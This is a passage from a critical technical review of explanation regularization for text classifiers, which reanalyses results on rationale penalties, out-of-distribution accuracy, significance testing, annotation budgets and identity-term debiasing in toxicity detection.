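| Cross-entropy | 91.51 | 93.43 | 81.53 | 53.68 | 51.28 | 40.94 |
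| KL divergence | 92.73 | 94.23 | 91.49 | 46.57 | 49.66 | 47.03 |
| Order loss | 87.31 | 93.62 | 89.65 | 55.26 | 50.66 | 44.41 |

In sentiment analysis, the choice of penalty makes little difference when the attribution method is attention. The averages for the six penalties are within a point of each other, and all six penalties beat the baseline on each of the three datasets. The choice matters more with input×gradient, where the averages range from 87.31 to 94.02. Absolute error has the highest sentiment average for every attribution method. On MNLI, no penalty is consistently best, and input×gradient usually does better than attention.

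UNIREX mostly failed to improve accuracy on unseen data. All six of its versions scored below the baseline on Amazon. Across the three sentiment datasets, it beat the baseline in only four of eighteen comparisons, and its largest gain on MNLI was 0.88 points. With cross-entropy, it scored 94.05 on SST but 74.67 on Movies, with a standard deviation of 14.49, so a developer who checked only the SST test score would have missed the problem.

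Scores on held-out ID data used during development suggest that ID performance can help in choosing a penalty, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that it is of little use. Picking the penalty with the highest development score for each attribution method and task would have given the best OOD average in four of the six cases, compared with one case on average for random picks. The two exceptions were the attention cases, where all the penalties scored about the same. On SST, input×gradient with order loss had a development score of 90.83, about 3 points below its score with absolute error, so the problem with order loss was already visible during development.

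### Contrast sets

On the edited IMDb reviews, contrast consistency was 73.90% without regularization. Input×gradient with absolute error raised it to 81.48%, and attention with cross-entropy gave the highest result, 81.76%. Input×gradient with order loss lowered it to 69.74%, and UNIREX with cross-entropy lowered it to 29.30%, with a standard deviation of 33.07.

These gains look like separate evidence from the gains in accuracy, but they are almost the same thing. If each review has one edited version, consistency can't be lower than

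accuracy on originals + accuracy on edited versions − 100.

Without regularization the two accuracies were 88.39 and 85.11, so consistency had to be at least 73.50, and it was only 0.40 points higher. Seventeen of the eighteen regularized versions are also within 0.6 points of their own minimums. When a classifier failed on a pair, it had nearly always given both versions the same label and so got exactly one wrong. The 7.58-point gain in consistency is therefore roughly the 2.73-point gain on the originals plus the 4.71-point gain on the edited versions. We would still expect the larger gain on the edited reviews if the classifier pays more attention to opinion words.

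For natural language inference, accuracy on the edited LIT examples rose from 43.73% to around 52% with most of the input×gradient versions, and to 56.42% for attention with squared error. Consistency, which Joshi and colleagues treat as the main measure, hardly changed. The baseline scored 16.84%, four of the six input×gradient versions scored lower, and the best attention version reached 19.29%. Since the baseline's standard deviation was 3.18 points, none of these versions clearly improved consistency. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless write that input×gradient and attention generally beat the baseline on all three contrast-set measures in both tasks.

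All eighteen regularized versions were more accurate than the baseline on the edited LIT examples, including the UNIREX versions that did worse than the baseline on MNLI. The extra loss may help here whichever attribution method it uses, or the three baseline runs may have been unusually poor.

The LIT figures for unedited examples can't settle this, because they seem to be copies of the MNLI figures. For the baseline and five of the six input×gradient versions, the mean and standard deviation of "original accuracy" on LIT match those of macro F1 on MNLI to two decimal places. Two different measures are unlikely to match this closely in six cases.

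### Functional tests and named entities

In the functional tests, which use artificial sentences, input×gradient had lower average failure rates than the baseline in both tasks. It did best overall with order loss, which had been the worst penalty to combine with it on reviews from other sources. Attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX consistently did worse than the baseline.

The individual failure rates show how uneven the gains are:

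| Functional test (failure rate, %) | No regularization | Absolute error | Cross-entropy | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: negative turned positive | 59.73 | 37.47 | 63.27 | 45.87 |
| Sentiment: positive turned negative, with distracting text | 32.20 | 35.00 | 19.00 | 29.13 |
| Sentiment: words that weaken an opinion | 23.85 | 27.38 | 25.00 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment: names replaced | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
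| Inference: one typing error | 15.88 | 12.33 | 9.66 | 10.77 |
| Inference: second sentence negated | 50.88 | 9.77 | 41.33 | 18.44 |
| Inference: first sentence negated | 99.88 | 91.69 | 98.65 | 99.88 |
| Inference: entity replaced in second sentence | 77.21 | 79.91 | 85.18 | 96.40 |

All the regularized classifiers in this table use input×gradient. With the absolute-error penalty, far fewer of them failed when a negation made a negative sentence positive. In natural language inference, negating the second sentence caused fewer failures with every penalty tested, but almost every classifier still failed when the first sentence was negated. Replacing an entity caused more failures with regularization than without it.

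A lower overall average also doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures in total, because Joshi and colleagues rescale the failure rates on each test so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If they did this for each row of the table, the difference of 1.21 points between the best and worst results on replaced names would count as much as the difference of 25.80 points on negative sentences turned positive.

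Their appendix adds two tasks, hate speech detection and named entity recognition, in which the classifier labels each token instead of the whole text to find names of people, places or organizations. For named entity recognition, the researchers trained the classifier on CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news stories, and tested it on OntoNotes, which also includes magazines, telephone conversations and websites. Input×gradient with absolute error raised the OntoNotes score from 20.78 to 21.73, and squared error and Huber loss gave similar results. Cross-entropy lowered it to 17.32 and order loss to 19.14.

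A gain of 0.95 points makes little practical difference to a classifier that scores about 21. The in-distribution score rose by slightly more, from 77.24 to 78.34, so the benefit wasn't confined to unseen data. It is unclear whether these scores are macro F1 or accuracy, because Joshi and colleagues call them macro F1 in the workshop version of the paper and accuracy in the latest version.

### Why some combinations might do better

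Joshi and colleagues suggest that absolute error succeeds in sentiment analysis because it best balances strictness and leniency in enforcing the rationale. Marked words can differ in importance, so a penalty that requires an exact match to the binary marks may make the classifier too confident about the importance of individual words in unfamiliar text. Order loss may be too lax, because it imposes no penalty once the marked words score even slightly higher than the others.

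The argument has a gap, because its own list of overly strict penalties includes absolute error. Perhaps the intended term was squared error, but that wouldn't help, because squared error is more tolerant of differences smaller than 1. A difference of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 under absolute error and only 0.01 under squared error. The argument also doesn't explain why all six penalties did about equally well with attention.

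The results for Huber loss suggest that penalty weight or chance could explain many of the differences between penalties. In these experiments, Huber loss was equivalent to squared error with half the penalty weight. With UNIREX, squared error scored 82.32 on Yelp and Huber loss scored 89.90. This 7.58-point difference came from either the halved weight or random variation across the three seeds, and it is larger than the gap between absolute error and order loss for input×gradient on the same dataset.

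Joshi and colleagues blame UNIREX's failures on the lack of a faithfulness objective. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't include a version of UNIREX trained for faithfulness.

*REFER* (2023) trains an extractor and a classifier together for three goals: correct labels, faithful rationales and agreement with human rationales. Training them together is difficult when the extractor makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. A small change in a word's score usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the extractor. *REFER* uses Adaptive Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation to estimate a useful gradient for these choices. The classification loss can then influence which words the extractor selects, and the classifier can adapt to the selection.

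*REFER* evaluates its model on OOD datasets, among others, and concludes that it outperforms earlier models in most cases. That conclusion covers faithfulness and agreement with human rationales as well as classification, so it doesn't by itself establish that OOD accuracy improved. Even an OOD accuracy gain over UNIREX wouldn't show that greater faithfulness caused it, because the two frameworks also differ in how they train the extractor.

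### How much three runs can prove

Joshi and colleagues tested their gains with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages in light of how much the runs behind them vary. They called a gain significant if *p* was below 0.05. Here *p* is the probability of a gain at least that large if regularization made no difference. With three runs on each side, the test statistic is

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √(*s*₁²/3 + *s*₀²/3),

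where *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation with regularization, and *m*₀ and *s*₀ are those without it.

For input×gradient with absolute error on Yelp, mean accuracy is 94.55 with regularization and 92.07 without it, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 2.66 respectively. This gives *t* = 2.48/1.55 = 1.60 and a one-sided *p* of about 0.12. If regularization had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur in about one comparison in eight.

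The table repeats the calculation for other results with input×gradient. The last column shows the marks from the workshop version by Joshi and colleagues, where only the best penalty for each dataset has a mark. The *p* values are calculated from rounded means and standard deviations, not from the individual runs.

| Dataset and penalty | Without | With | Recomputed *p* | Mark in the workshop version |
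|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, absolute error | 90.72 ± 1.36 | 92.02 ± 0.25 | 0.12 | similar to baseline |
| Yelp, absolute error | 92.07 ± 2.66 | 94.55 ± 0.30 | 0.12 | significantly better |
| Movies, absolute error | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 95.50 ± 1.32 | 0.14 | significantly better |
| MNLI, order loss | 46.15 ± 4.38 | 55.26 ± 3.56 | 0.03 | significantly better |
| MNLI, squared error | 46.15 ± 4.38 | 54.23 ± 2.67 | 0.03 | none |
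| OntoNotes, absolute error | 20.78 ± 0.41 | 21.73 ± 0.31 | 0.02 | significantly better |
| e-SNLI (ID), order loss | 76.18 ± 1.28 | 79.11 ± 0.87 | 0.02 | significantly better |

The recomputed values agree with the significance marks for MNLI, OntoNotes and e-SNLI but not for Yelp and Movies, and rounding can't explain the disagreement. With three runs on each side, *t* must reach 2.13 for *p* to fall below 0.05. The best of the eighteen averages on Yelp is 94.75, for attention with absolute error. Even if its three runs had been identical, *t* would have been only 1.75 because of the spread of the baseline runs. The highest possible values of *t* on Amazon and Movies are 1.86 and 1.74. So none of the 54 sentiment comparisons on unseen datasets can be significant under this test. Joshi and colleagues may have applied the test to something other than the three run averages, or made an error.

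Every average in the Movies column fits a test set of 200 reviews, so each run's score must be a multiple of 0.5. Only two sets of three such scores match the baseline's mean of 89.83 and sample standard deviation of 6.79: 82, 93.5 and 94, or 83.5, 89 and 97. The same calculation for input×gradient with absolute error gives either 94, 96 and 96.5 or 94.5, 95 and 97. If the first baseline set is right, two of the three ordinary classifiers did nearly as well as the regularized ones, and one bad baseline run accounts for most of the gain in average accuracy. If the second is right, one ordinary classifier did at least as well as any of the regularized ones.

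The gains in sentiment analysis may still be real, because a test with so few runs would miss many true effects. The regularized runs were also much more consistent, and preventing an occasional bad run would be useful. But three seeds are too few to tell whether regularization prevents bad runs or the baseline happened to include one. All six attention versions beat the baseline on all three datasets, but this adds little evidence because every comparison uses the same three baseline classifiers. Ferreira and colleagues later trained with fifteen seeds and found smaller gains.

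The consistency gain on IMDb is borderline, with a *p* of about 0.045 for input×gradient with absolute error and about 0.054 for attention with absolute error. On MNLI, four of the six input×gradient versions have a *p* below 0.05. None of these results meets the threshold of about 0.003 that a strict correction for eighteen comparisons would require. The MNLI gains are still more convincing than the sentiment gains because they are larger relative to the variation between runs.

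Other figures from Joshi and colleagues also suggest that the results vary from one set of runs to another. In the December 2022 version by Joshi and colleagues, a comparison with word lists includes what is nearly a repeat of the main experiment, using input×gradient, absolute error and human rationales for 93% of the training texts. The gains over the baseline were 0.56 points on Amazon, 1.21 on Yelp and 5.00 on Movies, compared with 1.30, 2.48 and 5.67 in the main experiment. (The latest version prints the same scores under UNIREX, so one of the two labels must be wrong.)

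The appendix also reports an "opportunity cost", the share of test texts that only the ordinary classifier gets right minus the share that only the regularized one gets right. This equals the ordinary classifier's accuracy minus the regularized one's, because texts that both get right cancel out. For order loss with input×gradient on Yelp, the difference is 4.12 points in the main results, but the appendix gives 19.86. Either the two figures come from different runs or one of the calculations is wrong.

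### Whether ID performance really stays the same

Joshi and colleagues' main finding is that explanation regularization has little effect on in-distribution performance and a large effect on out-of-distribution performance. On SST, in-distribution performance did change little, with all eighteen averages between 93.81 and 94.92, close to the baseline's 94.22.

On e-SNLI, five of the six penalties raised macro F1 from 76.18 to about 79 when used with input×gradient, and the recomputed *p* for each is between 0.02 and 0.03. With UNIREX, the average score fell below the baseline with all six penalties, to as low as 69.05. The workshop version of the paper marks the gain for order loss as significant. In the latest version, Joshi and colleagues say that no regularized classifier did significantly better on in-distribution data, although the scores and standard deviations are the same in both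 versions.

In sentiment analysis, in-distribution (ID) accuracy stayed the same, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) gains don't pass the researchers' own test. In natural language inference, several OOD gains do pass it, but ID performance also rose. Five penalties raised ID performance by about 3 points on that task and OOD macro F1 by 6 to 9 points. Neither task alone provides firm evidence that the penalties improve OOD performance while leaving ID performance unchanged.

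A general improvement in training could produce this pattern, and the baseline had plenty of room to improve. The ordinary classifier had a macro F1 of only 46.15 on MNLI. Guessing at random among the three labels of natural language inference (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither) gives about 33 if the labels are equally common. The classifier's ID score of 76.18 is also low for a transformer. The BERT classifiers of McCoy and colleagues all had an ID accuracy above 83% on natural language inference, though they used different data and a different measure.

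Joshi and colleagues do not explain the low baseline in the latest version of their paper or its appendix. The learning rate, which they chose on SST, may have been poorly suited to e-SNLI. If so, the alignment penalty may have partly compensated for poor training, and a well-trained classifier would gain less from it. Repeating the experiment with a stronger baseline would test this.

### Gains without much alignment

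If the classifiers improved because their attributions moved towards the human rationales, the alignment penalty should have fallen during training. The appendix to the December 2022 version by Joshi and colleagues records how far it fell on the SST training set with input×gradient, from its highest value to its lowest:

| Penalty | Fall in the penalty during training | Average accuracy on Amazon, Yelp and Movies |
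|---|---|---|
| Order loss | 47.97% | 87.31 |
| Squared error | 18.35% | 90.92 |
| Huber loss | 16.67% | 91.55 |
| Absolute error | 1.29% | 94.02 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.90% | 91.51 |

The penalty with the best OOD average fell by only 1.29% during training, and the penalty that fell most had the worst OOD average. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the same change in attributions affects each formula differently, but a 1.29% fall is still small. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, as the scaling is meant to ensure, absolute error is roughly the share of words with the wrong score, so training corrected only about one wrong score in eighty.

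Joshi and colleagues warn that if the alignment penalty doesn't fall, a slight gain in performance is "likely a mirage caused by lucky random seeds". Their best sentiment analysis result nearly fits this description, although the gain on Movies wasn't slight.

They also varied the penalty weight λ for absolute error. Average accuracy over the three unseen datasets was 91.46 with a λ of 0.5, 94.02 with 1, 91.68 with 10, 94.25 with 100 and 93.60 with 300. They interpret this as a general rise with λ. The dip at 10 is probably noise, because a real effect of λ would be unlikely to appear at 1, nearly vanish at 10 and return at 100. If so, averages over three seeds can be off by 2 points or more, which is large compared with the total gain of 3.15 points from absolute error.

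Across successive points in training, SST accuracy tended to be higher when the alignment penalty was lower. The relationship was strongest for absolute error, where the penalty still accounted for no more than 11% of the variation in accuracy. Both measures can also improve simply because training continues, so the correlation is weak evidence that better alignment causes better classification. The comparison also covers only SST, where regularization made almost no difference to accuracy.

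## How many rationales are needed, and from what source

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues had a rationale for every training text. Someone applying explanation regularization to a new task usually has only labels, and must decide who or what should mark the rationales, for how many texts, and whether collecting more labels would help more for the same effort.

### Highlighted words, written reasons and word lists

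The most direct source is a person who highlights words in each text, as in the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues.

Researchers can also extract rationales from written explanations. *e-SNLI* (2018) introduced a large set of sentence pairs in which annotators explained each label in writing and highlighted words. Stacey and colleagues mark a word in the pair if it occurs in the explanation, but they skip very common words because an "a" in the explanation would otherwise mark every "a" in the pair. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", an annotator explained the label "contradiction" by writing "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", so they mark "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

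How much annotators highlight can depend on the label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that e-SNLI's rationales cover close to 40% of the words when the second sentence follows from the first, but only 16% when the pair is neutral. One reason is that annotators got different instructions for different labels, as Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) point out in *What to Learn, and How*. The number of highlighted words is therefore a clue to the label. A classifier trained with an alignment penalty can't use this clue directly, because it isn't given highlights for test texts.

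Rationales take the least work to obtain from a lexicon, a list of words that matter for the task. A program marks every listed word in the training texts, so nobody has to read the texts.

### How SST got its rationales

Joshi and colleagues used SST rationales that were generated by a program rather than highlighted by people. SST stores each sentence as a tree that divides it into phrases and the phrases into words, with a sentiment rating from −2 to 2 for each part. The program, written by Carton and colleagues (2020), starts with the whole sentence and works down the tree, marking a phrase if its rating is stronger than that of everything inside it.

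Suppose "the greatest family-oriented" has a rating of 1.8 and none of its parts exceeds 1.5. The program marks the whole phrase, including "the". If "greatest" alone had a rating of 1.8, the whole phrase would rate no higher, and the program would examine the phrase's parts instead. Taken literally, the rule would also mark every neutral word, since a single word has no parts to compare it with. The program must have another condition, because its rationales cover only 35% of the text on average. Kamp and colleagues follow the same procedure but report 46%, so the details or the way of counting must differ.

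These rationales differ from the reasons a person would give. The rule selects phrases by the strength of their rating, whether positive or negative, so it can mark praise in a negative review. It is also meant to include every strong phrase, while annotators usually stop after a few.

If the gains on Amazon, Yelp and Movies are real, they show that telling a classifier which words carry sentiment helps, but not that ordinary highlighting would help as much. The SST rationales also draw on ratings for every phrase in the dataset, which is far more annotation than one set of highlights per sentence.

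People have since highlighted rationales in small parts of SST. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), 156 people chose labels and highlighted their reasons, producing 1,578 annotations. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses those highlights and a second set from annotators with linguistic training, who saw the correct label before highlighting. Comparing models trained on such highlights with models trained on the derived rationales for the same sentences would show how much the source matters.

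Carton and colleagues (2020) also tested how useful the derived rationales are to RoBERTa on ID data. They removed all words outside the rationales from the test sentences, and in a second version from the training sentences too. RoBERTa classified SST no more accurately in either version than with full sentences, whereas on the Movies reviews it was more accurate with the rationales alone. They rate SST's rationales as poor for this purpose. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that regularization left SST accuracy almost unchanged.

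### A sentiment lexicon in place of rationales

If SST's rationales resemble a sentiment dictionary, a real dictionary might work just as well. Joshi and colleagues combined two lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet, into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases. They dropped 136 entries that one lexicon rated positive and the other negative. The list matched at least one word in 93% of the SST training texts.

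The table compares the two sources. Accuracy is the average over Amazon, Yelp and Movies, where the ordinary classifier scored 90.87. Consistency is contrast consistency on the edited IMDb reviews, where the ordinary classifier scored 73.90.

| Training | Accuracy: SST rationales | Accuracy: lexicon | Consistency: SST rationales | Consistency: lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient, absolute error | 94.02 | 93.98 | 81.48 | 83.47 |
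| Input×gradient, Huber loss | 91.55 | 92.98 | 75.82 | 79.58 |
| Attention, absolute error | 94.37 | 93.57 | 81.28 | 83.47 |
| Attention, Huber loss | 94.16 | 93.94 | 80.40 | 79.58 |

On unseen datasets the lexicon did about as well as the SST rationales. It was clearly ahead only for input×gradient with Huber loss, and with attention it was slightly behind on all three datasets. (The UNIREX scores are unusable for absolute error, because most of the lexicon row repeats scores that the main experiment reports for SST rationales.)

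The comparison is also less fair than Joshi and colleagues describe. They write that they withheld the SST rationales from the 7% of texts that the lexicon missed, but the scores for the SST rationales come from the main experiment, where every text had one. When they ran nearly the same experiment with rationales for 93% of the texts, the average was 93.13, which would put the lexicon 0.85 points ahead. These two runs, with almost the same training, thus differ by more than the lexicon and the SST rationales do in the first row of the table.

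The contrast-set results seem to favor the lexicon, but some of them can't be right. For attention with Huber loss and the lexicon, accuracies of 91.12 on the originals and 91.94 on the edited versions imply a consistency of at least 83.06, yet the table gives 79.58. The corresponding figure for input×gradient is also too low. Several lexicon scores are identical to two decimal places under different training methods, which suggests copying errors.

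Joshi and colleagues conclude that the lexicon did worse than SST rationales on functional tests. Three versions trained on SST rationales had a lower average failure rate than the ordinary classifier, but only one version trained with the lexicon did. They suggest that a general word list may keep a classifier from learning what harder examples require.

These averages again use the rescaled failure rates, which exaggerate small differences on easy tests. For input×gradient, the plain average of the 17 failure rates is lower with the lexicon, at 10.8% versus 11.8% with absolute error and 9.6% versus 10.6% with Huber loss. A few hard tests dominate the plain average, so it doesn't prove that the lexicon is better, but the evidence that it is worse is weak.

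For sentiment analysis, a free word list appears to work roughly as well as the SST rationales. Few other tasks have a comparable resource. For example, no dictionary could list in advance the words that make one sentence contradict another. Joshi and colleagues tested lexicons of relevant words only on sentiment analysis.

### Rationales for 5, 15 or 50% of the texts

Where no lexicon exists, a developer might annotate only some of the texts. Joshi and colleagues kept rationales for 5, 15 or 50% of the SST training set, which is about 350, 1,040 or 3,460 texts. They used input×gradient with absolute error and chose the texts in five ways:

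- at random
- lowest confidence, the texts for which an ordinary classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability
- highest confidence, the opposite
- lowest importance, the texts whose top attribution scores were lowest on average, so that no word stood out
- highest importance, the opposite

The table gives average accuracy on Amazon, Yelp and Movies. Without rationales the average was 90.87, and with all of them it was 94.02.

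| Selection | 5% | 15% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.44 | 89.03 | 90.64 |
| Lowest confidence | 92.46 | 88.23 | 77.74 |
| Highest confidence | 91.98 | 91.73 | 92.54 |
| Lowest importance | 94.40 | 93.49 | 92.27 |
| Highest importance | 91.35 | 92.43 | 91.33 |

Using rationales for 5% of the texts gave better results than using them for 15% in four of the five rows. It also gave better results than using them for 50% in four rows, though in one of these the difference was only 0.02 points. With random selection, 15% and 50% both did worse than no rationales. If human rationales give the classifier useful information, ten times as many should help at least as much.

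One possible cause is the way Joshi and colleagues filled their training batches. They made sure that at least a third of each batch had rationales, so that the alignment penalty would not vanish when few texts had them. With rationales for 5% of the texts, those texts appeared about seven times as often as they otherwise would, and with 15% about twice as often. At 50% the batches needed hardly any adjustment. The experiment therefore varied both the number of rationales and how often the classifier saw the labels of the texts that had them. Training on the same batches without the penalty would separate the two effects.

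Lowest-confidence selection at 50% averages 77.73% on Yelp, with a standard deviation of 26.53 over three runs. At least one run must have scored below 50% to produce these figures, and two runs at about 93% and one at 47% would fit them. A single failed run therefore explains the low average. The selection strategy may have caused the failure, since the texts on which a classifier is unsure or wrong include the hardest ones and perhaps some with wrong labels, but one failure in three runs isn't enough to establish this.

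Joshi and colleagues recommend selecting rationales by lowest importance, which did best at 5% and 15% of the rationales and, at 5%, matched the full set. But they identified the best strategy from the OOD results, which a developer wouldn't have. Going by accuracy on held-out SST texts, a developer would have chosen random selection at 5%, highest importance at 15% and highest confidence at 50%. The OOD averages for those choices are 92.44, 92.43 and 92.54, all about halfway between the averages for training without rationales and training with all of them. The number of rationales makes no visible difference to these averages.

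In the functional tests, only the classifier with all the rationales had a lower average failure rate than the ordinary one. The budget experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a few hundred rationales may bring part of the OOD gain on other review datasets, if that gain is real. Three seeds are too few to determine whether using 5% of the rationales is better than using 50%.

### Half an hour of highlighting against a day of labeling

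Collecting rationales also leaves annotators less time to label additional examples. Joshi and colleagues had 178 crowd workers annotate 200 SST sentences, with three workers per sentence for each kind of annotation. On average, highlighting a rationale for a given label took 110 seconds, choosing a label took 141 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds.

These times are surprisingly long for sentences of about 19 words, and they don't fit the reported pay. Workers received $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for a rationale and $0.35 for both, which at the measured speeds comes to $6.40, $9.79 and $4.79 an hour. Joshi and colleagues state that everyone earned at least $16 an hour. If each time is the total for three workers, the first two wages exceed $16 but the third is only $14.37. The measured times may include periods when nobody was working. A rationale cost more than a label, although it took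 less time.

Joshi and colleagues used the annotation times to calculate how many annotations would fit in different time budgets. They started with 1,000 labeled SST sentences and added either new labeled sentences, rationales for the existing sentences, or new sentences with both labels and rationales. The table gives contrast consistency on IMDb, with the number of added annotations in brackets.

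| Extra time | Labels only | Rationales only | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.84 | 71.84 | 71.84 |
| 10 minutes | 68.17 (4) | 73.82 (5) | 65.00 (2) |
| 30 minutes | 68.74 (13) | 72.15 (16) | 65.22 (7) |
| 5 hours | 71.58 (128) | 72.40 (163) | 74.48 (68) |
| 24 hours | 71.56 (615) | 73.39 (783) | 70.67 (328) |
| 48 hours | 77.12 (1,229) | 73.39 (1,556) | 78.74 (657) |

Their main result is that 30 minutes of rationales give about the same accuracy on unseen datasets as 24 hours of labels, with or without rationales. That compares 16 rationales with 615 labels. The contrast-set figures for the two are also close, at 72.15 and 71.56, but this is because neither kind of annotation had a measurable effect on the starting value of 71.84. On held-out SST sentences, where the runs varied less, 24 hours of labels gave 92.42% and 30 minutes of rationales gave 91.23%.

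In the ten-minute row, consistency fell by 6.84 points, although two new sentences can hardly change a classifier trained on 1,000. Random variation is therefore large, and differences of that size elsewhere in the table, including the gain from 48 hours of labels, could easily be chance too. Still, consistency was highest after 48 hours of annotation that included labels, and rationales alone were 3.73 points behind labels alone.

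The description of this experiment has several errors. Joshi and colleagues write that rationales alone lowered consistency at every budget below 48 hours and then raised it significantly, but that pattern appears in the column for labels alone. The 1,556 rationales at 48 hours can't all belong to the 1,000 starting sentences. The results for 24 and 48 hours of rationales are identical, including their standard deviations. Joshi and colleagues attribute the early losses from new labels to a mismatch between their crowd workers and SST's original annotators, but the crowd workers annotated only 200 sentences, to measure annotation time, and the added training examples came from SST.

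The study must therefore have used SST's derived rationales, even though its figure for annotation time came from people highlighting words. It doesn't show what half an hour of actual highlighting would achieve.

### Small training sets

The best evidence here for the value of real highlights is in-distribution (ID). In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the film reviews and highlights of Zaidan and colleagues, with a KL penalty that pulled last-layer attention towards the highlighted words.

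| Training reviews | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% |

The gain shrinks from 6.0 to 2.9 points as the training set doubles. With more labeled reviews, a classifier can learn more of the relevant words on its own. Stacey and colleagues had about 550,000 sentence pairs, so they doubted in advance that such gains would carry over to their task.

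The table also shows that 600 reviews with rationales gave slightly better accuracy than 1,200 with labels only. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most of the annotators Zaidan and colleagues timed, so the two options would take about equally long. Rationales are therefore more useful when new texts are scarce, as with rare diseases or small languages, but have no clear advantage when unlabeled texts are plentiful.

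Pruthi and colleagues also removed growing shares of the marks at random and retrained. Accuracy fell as they removed more marks, with a correlation of −0.72, so the gain depended on the marks and not merely on having an extra loss. This test removed correct marks without adding wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well randomly chosen words would do in their place.

### Missing words and misleading rationales

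Rationales can also differ in quality within a dataset. Carton and colleagues (2021) studied this with a different design, in which one BERT selects words and a second classifies from those words. They tested only in-distribution. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the classifier decides whether a proposed answer is correct. An ordinary BERT got 68% right when it saw the full passage and 74% when it saw only the sentences that people had marked.

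They then dropped marked words from the rationales, and the advantage over the full passage disappeared once about 40% were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On e-SNLI and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the classifier needed over 90% of the marked words. Leaving out evidence is therefore worse than including too much, at least when the classifier sees only the rationale. Under explanation regularization the classifier still reads the whole text, so gaps should matter less. They should matter even less in sentiment analysis, where Carton and colleagues (2020) found that rationales are redundant, with several marked words pointing to the same label.

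About a quarter of the MultiRC rationales led BERT to the wrong answer. With the full passage, it would have answered 27% of those questions correctly. Training on such rationales might do harm, so Carton and colleagues (2021) tried ignoring every rationale from which the classifier couldn't predict the correct label.

With this selective training, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. The model also became worse at finding the marked words in examples with good rationales, possibly because it had fewer rationales to learn from.

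Other changes worked better, such as penalizing the model more for missing a marked word than for selecting an extra one. The best of the 72 variants tested on MultiRC beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points. The best gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where it wasn't statistically significant. Without any of these changes, training on rationales lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on MultiRC and 1.9 on e-SNLI.

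## Penalizing reliance on words that should not matter

People can also guide a classifier by listing words that it should not use. A filter for abusive comments may learn that "gay" signals abuse because the word often appears in insults, and then flag the sentence "I am gay". The alignment penalty then pushes the attributions of the listed words towards zero:

alignment penalty = Σ *a*ᵢ²,

where the sum covers only the listed words in the text. Suppose the attributions for "I am gay" are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and "gay" is on the list. The penalty is 0.49. It falls to 0.01 if the score of "gay" falls to 0.1, whatever happens to the scores of "I" and "am".

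Like a lexicon of relevant words, a list of words that should not matter takes little effort to compile. But it works only for spurious cues that someone already knows about. Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, countered the punctuation they had planted by marking the words that should matter. Penalizing the listed words also doesn't stop the classifier from relying on any other word, including another spurious cue.

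### Identity terms in toxic comments

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labeled about 10% of the comments toxic. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which detects short sequences of words. With ordinary training, it gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a 0.085 probability.

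They computed attributions with integrated gradients. This method starts from an uninformative input, moves in a straight line towards the real text, and averages the gradients along the way:

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average gradient between *x*′ and *x*,

where *x* is the real input and *x*′ the uninformative one. The averaging matters because the gradients at the real text may be near zero when the classifier is sure of its answer. It is also expensive. With 50 points along the line, training took 30 minutes instead of one.

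The table compares the penalty with two simpler remedies. One gives comments with identity terms more weight in training, and the other replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The last two columns show results on artificial sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", filled with different identity terms. AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The false-positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

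| Training | F1, all comments (ID) | F1, comments with identity terms (ID) | AUC, artificial sentences | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| More weight | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The penalty did not hurt performance on ordinary comments and may have improved it. Each figure is an average of five runs, and Liu and Avci report a largest variance of 0.012 for the first column. With that variance, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.11, far more than the F1 gain of 0.024, but if they meant that 0.012 is the standard deviation, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

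The artificial sentences show a much larger change. The placeholder makes sentences about different groups identical, so its gap is automatically zero and AUC is more informative there. The penalty had the best AUC and avoided the placeholder's heavy loss of F1. It also brought "I am gay" and "I am straight" to almost the same probability, 0.141 and 0.144.

The ordinary classifier showed less of this bias on real comments than on the artificial sentences. Among comments with identity terms, it wrongly flagged 1.1% and missed toxicity in 5.7%. With the penalty, these figures were 0.8% and 5.8%. In the example sentences that Liu and Avci print, only the other words make a sentence toxic, so a classifier could ignore identity terms and still label every sentence correctly. They acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult.

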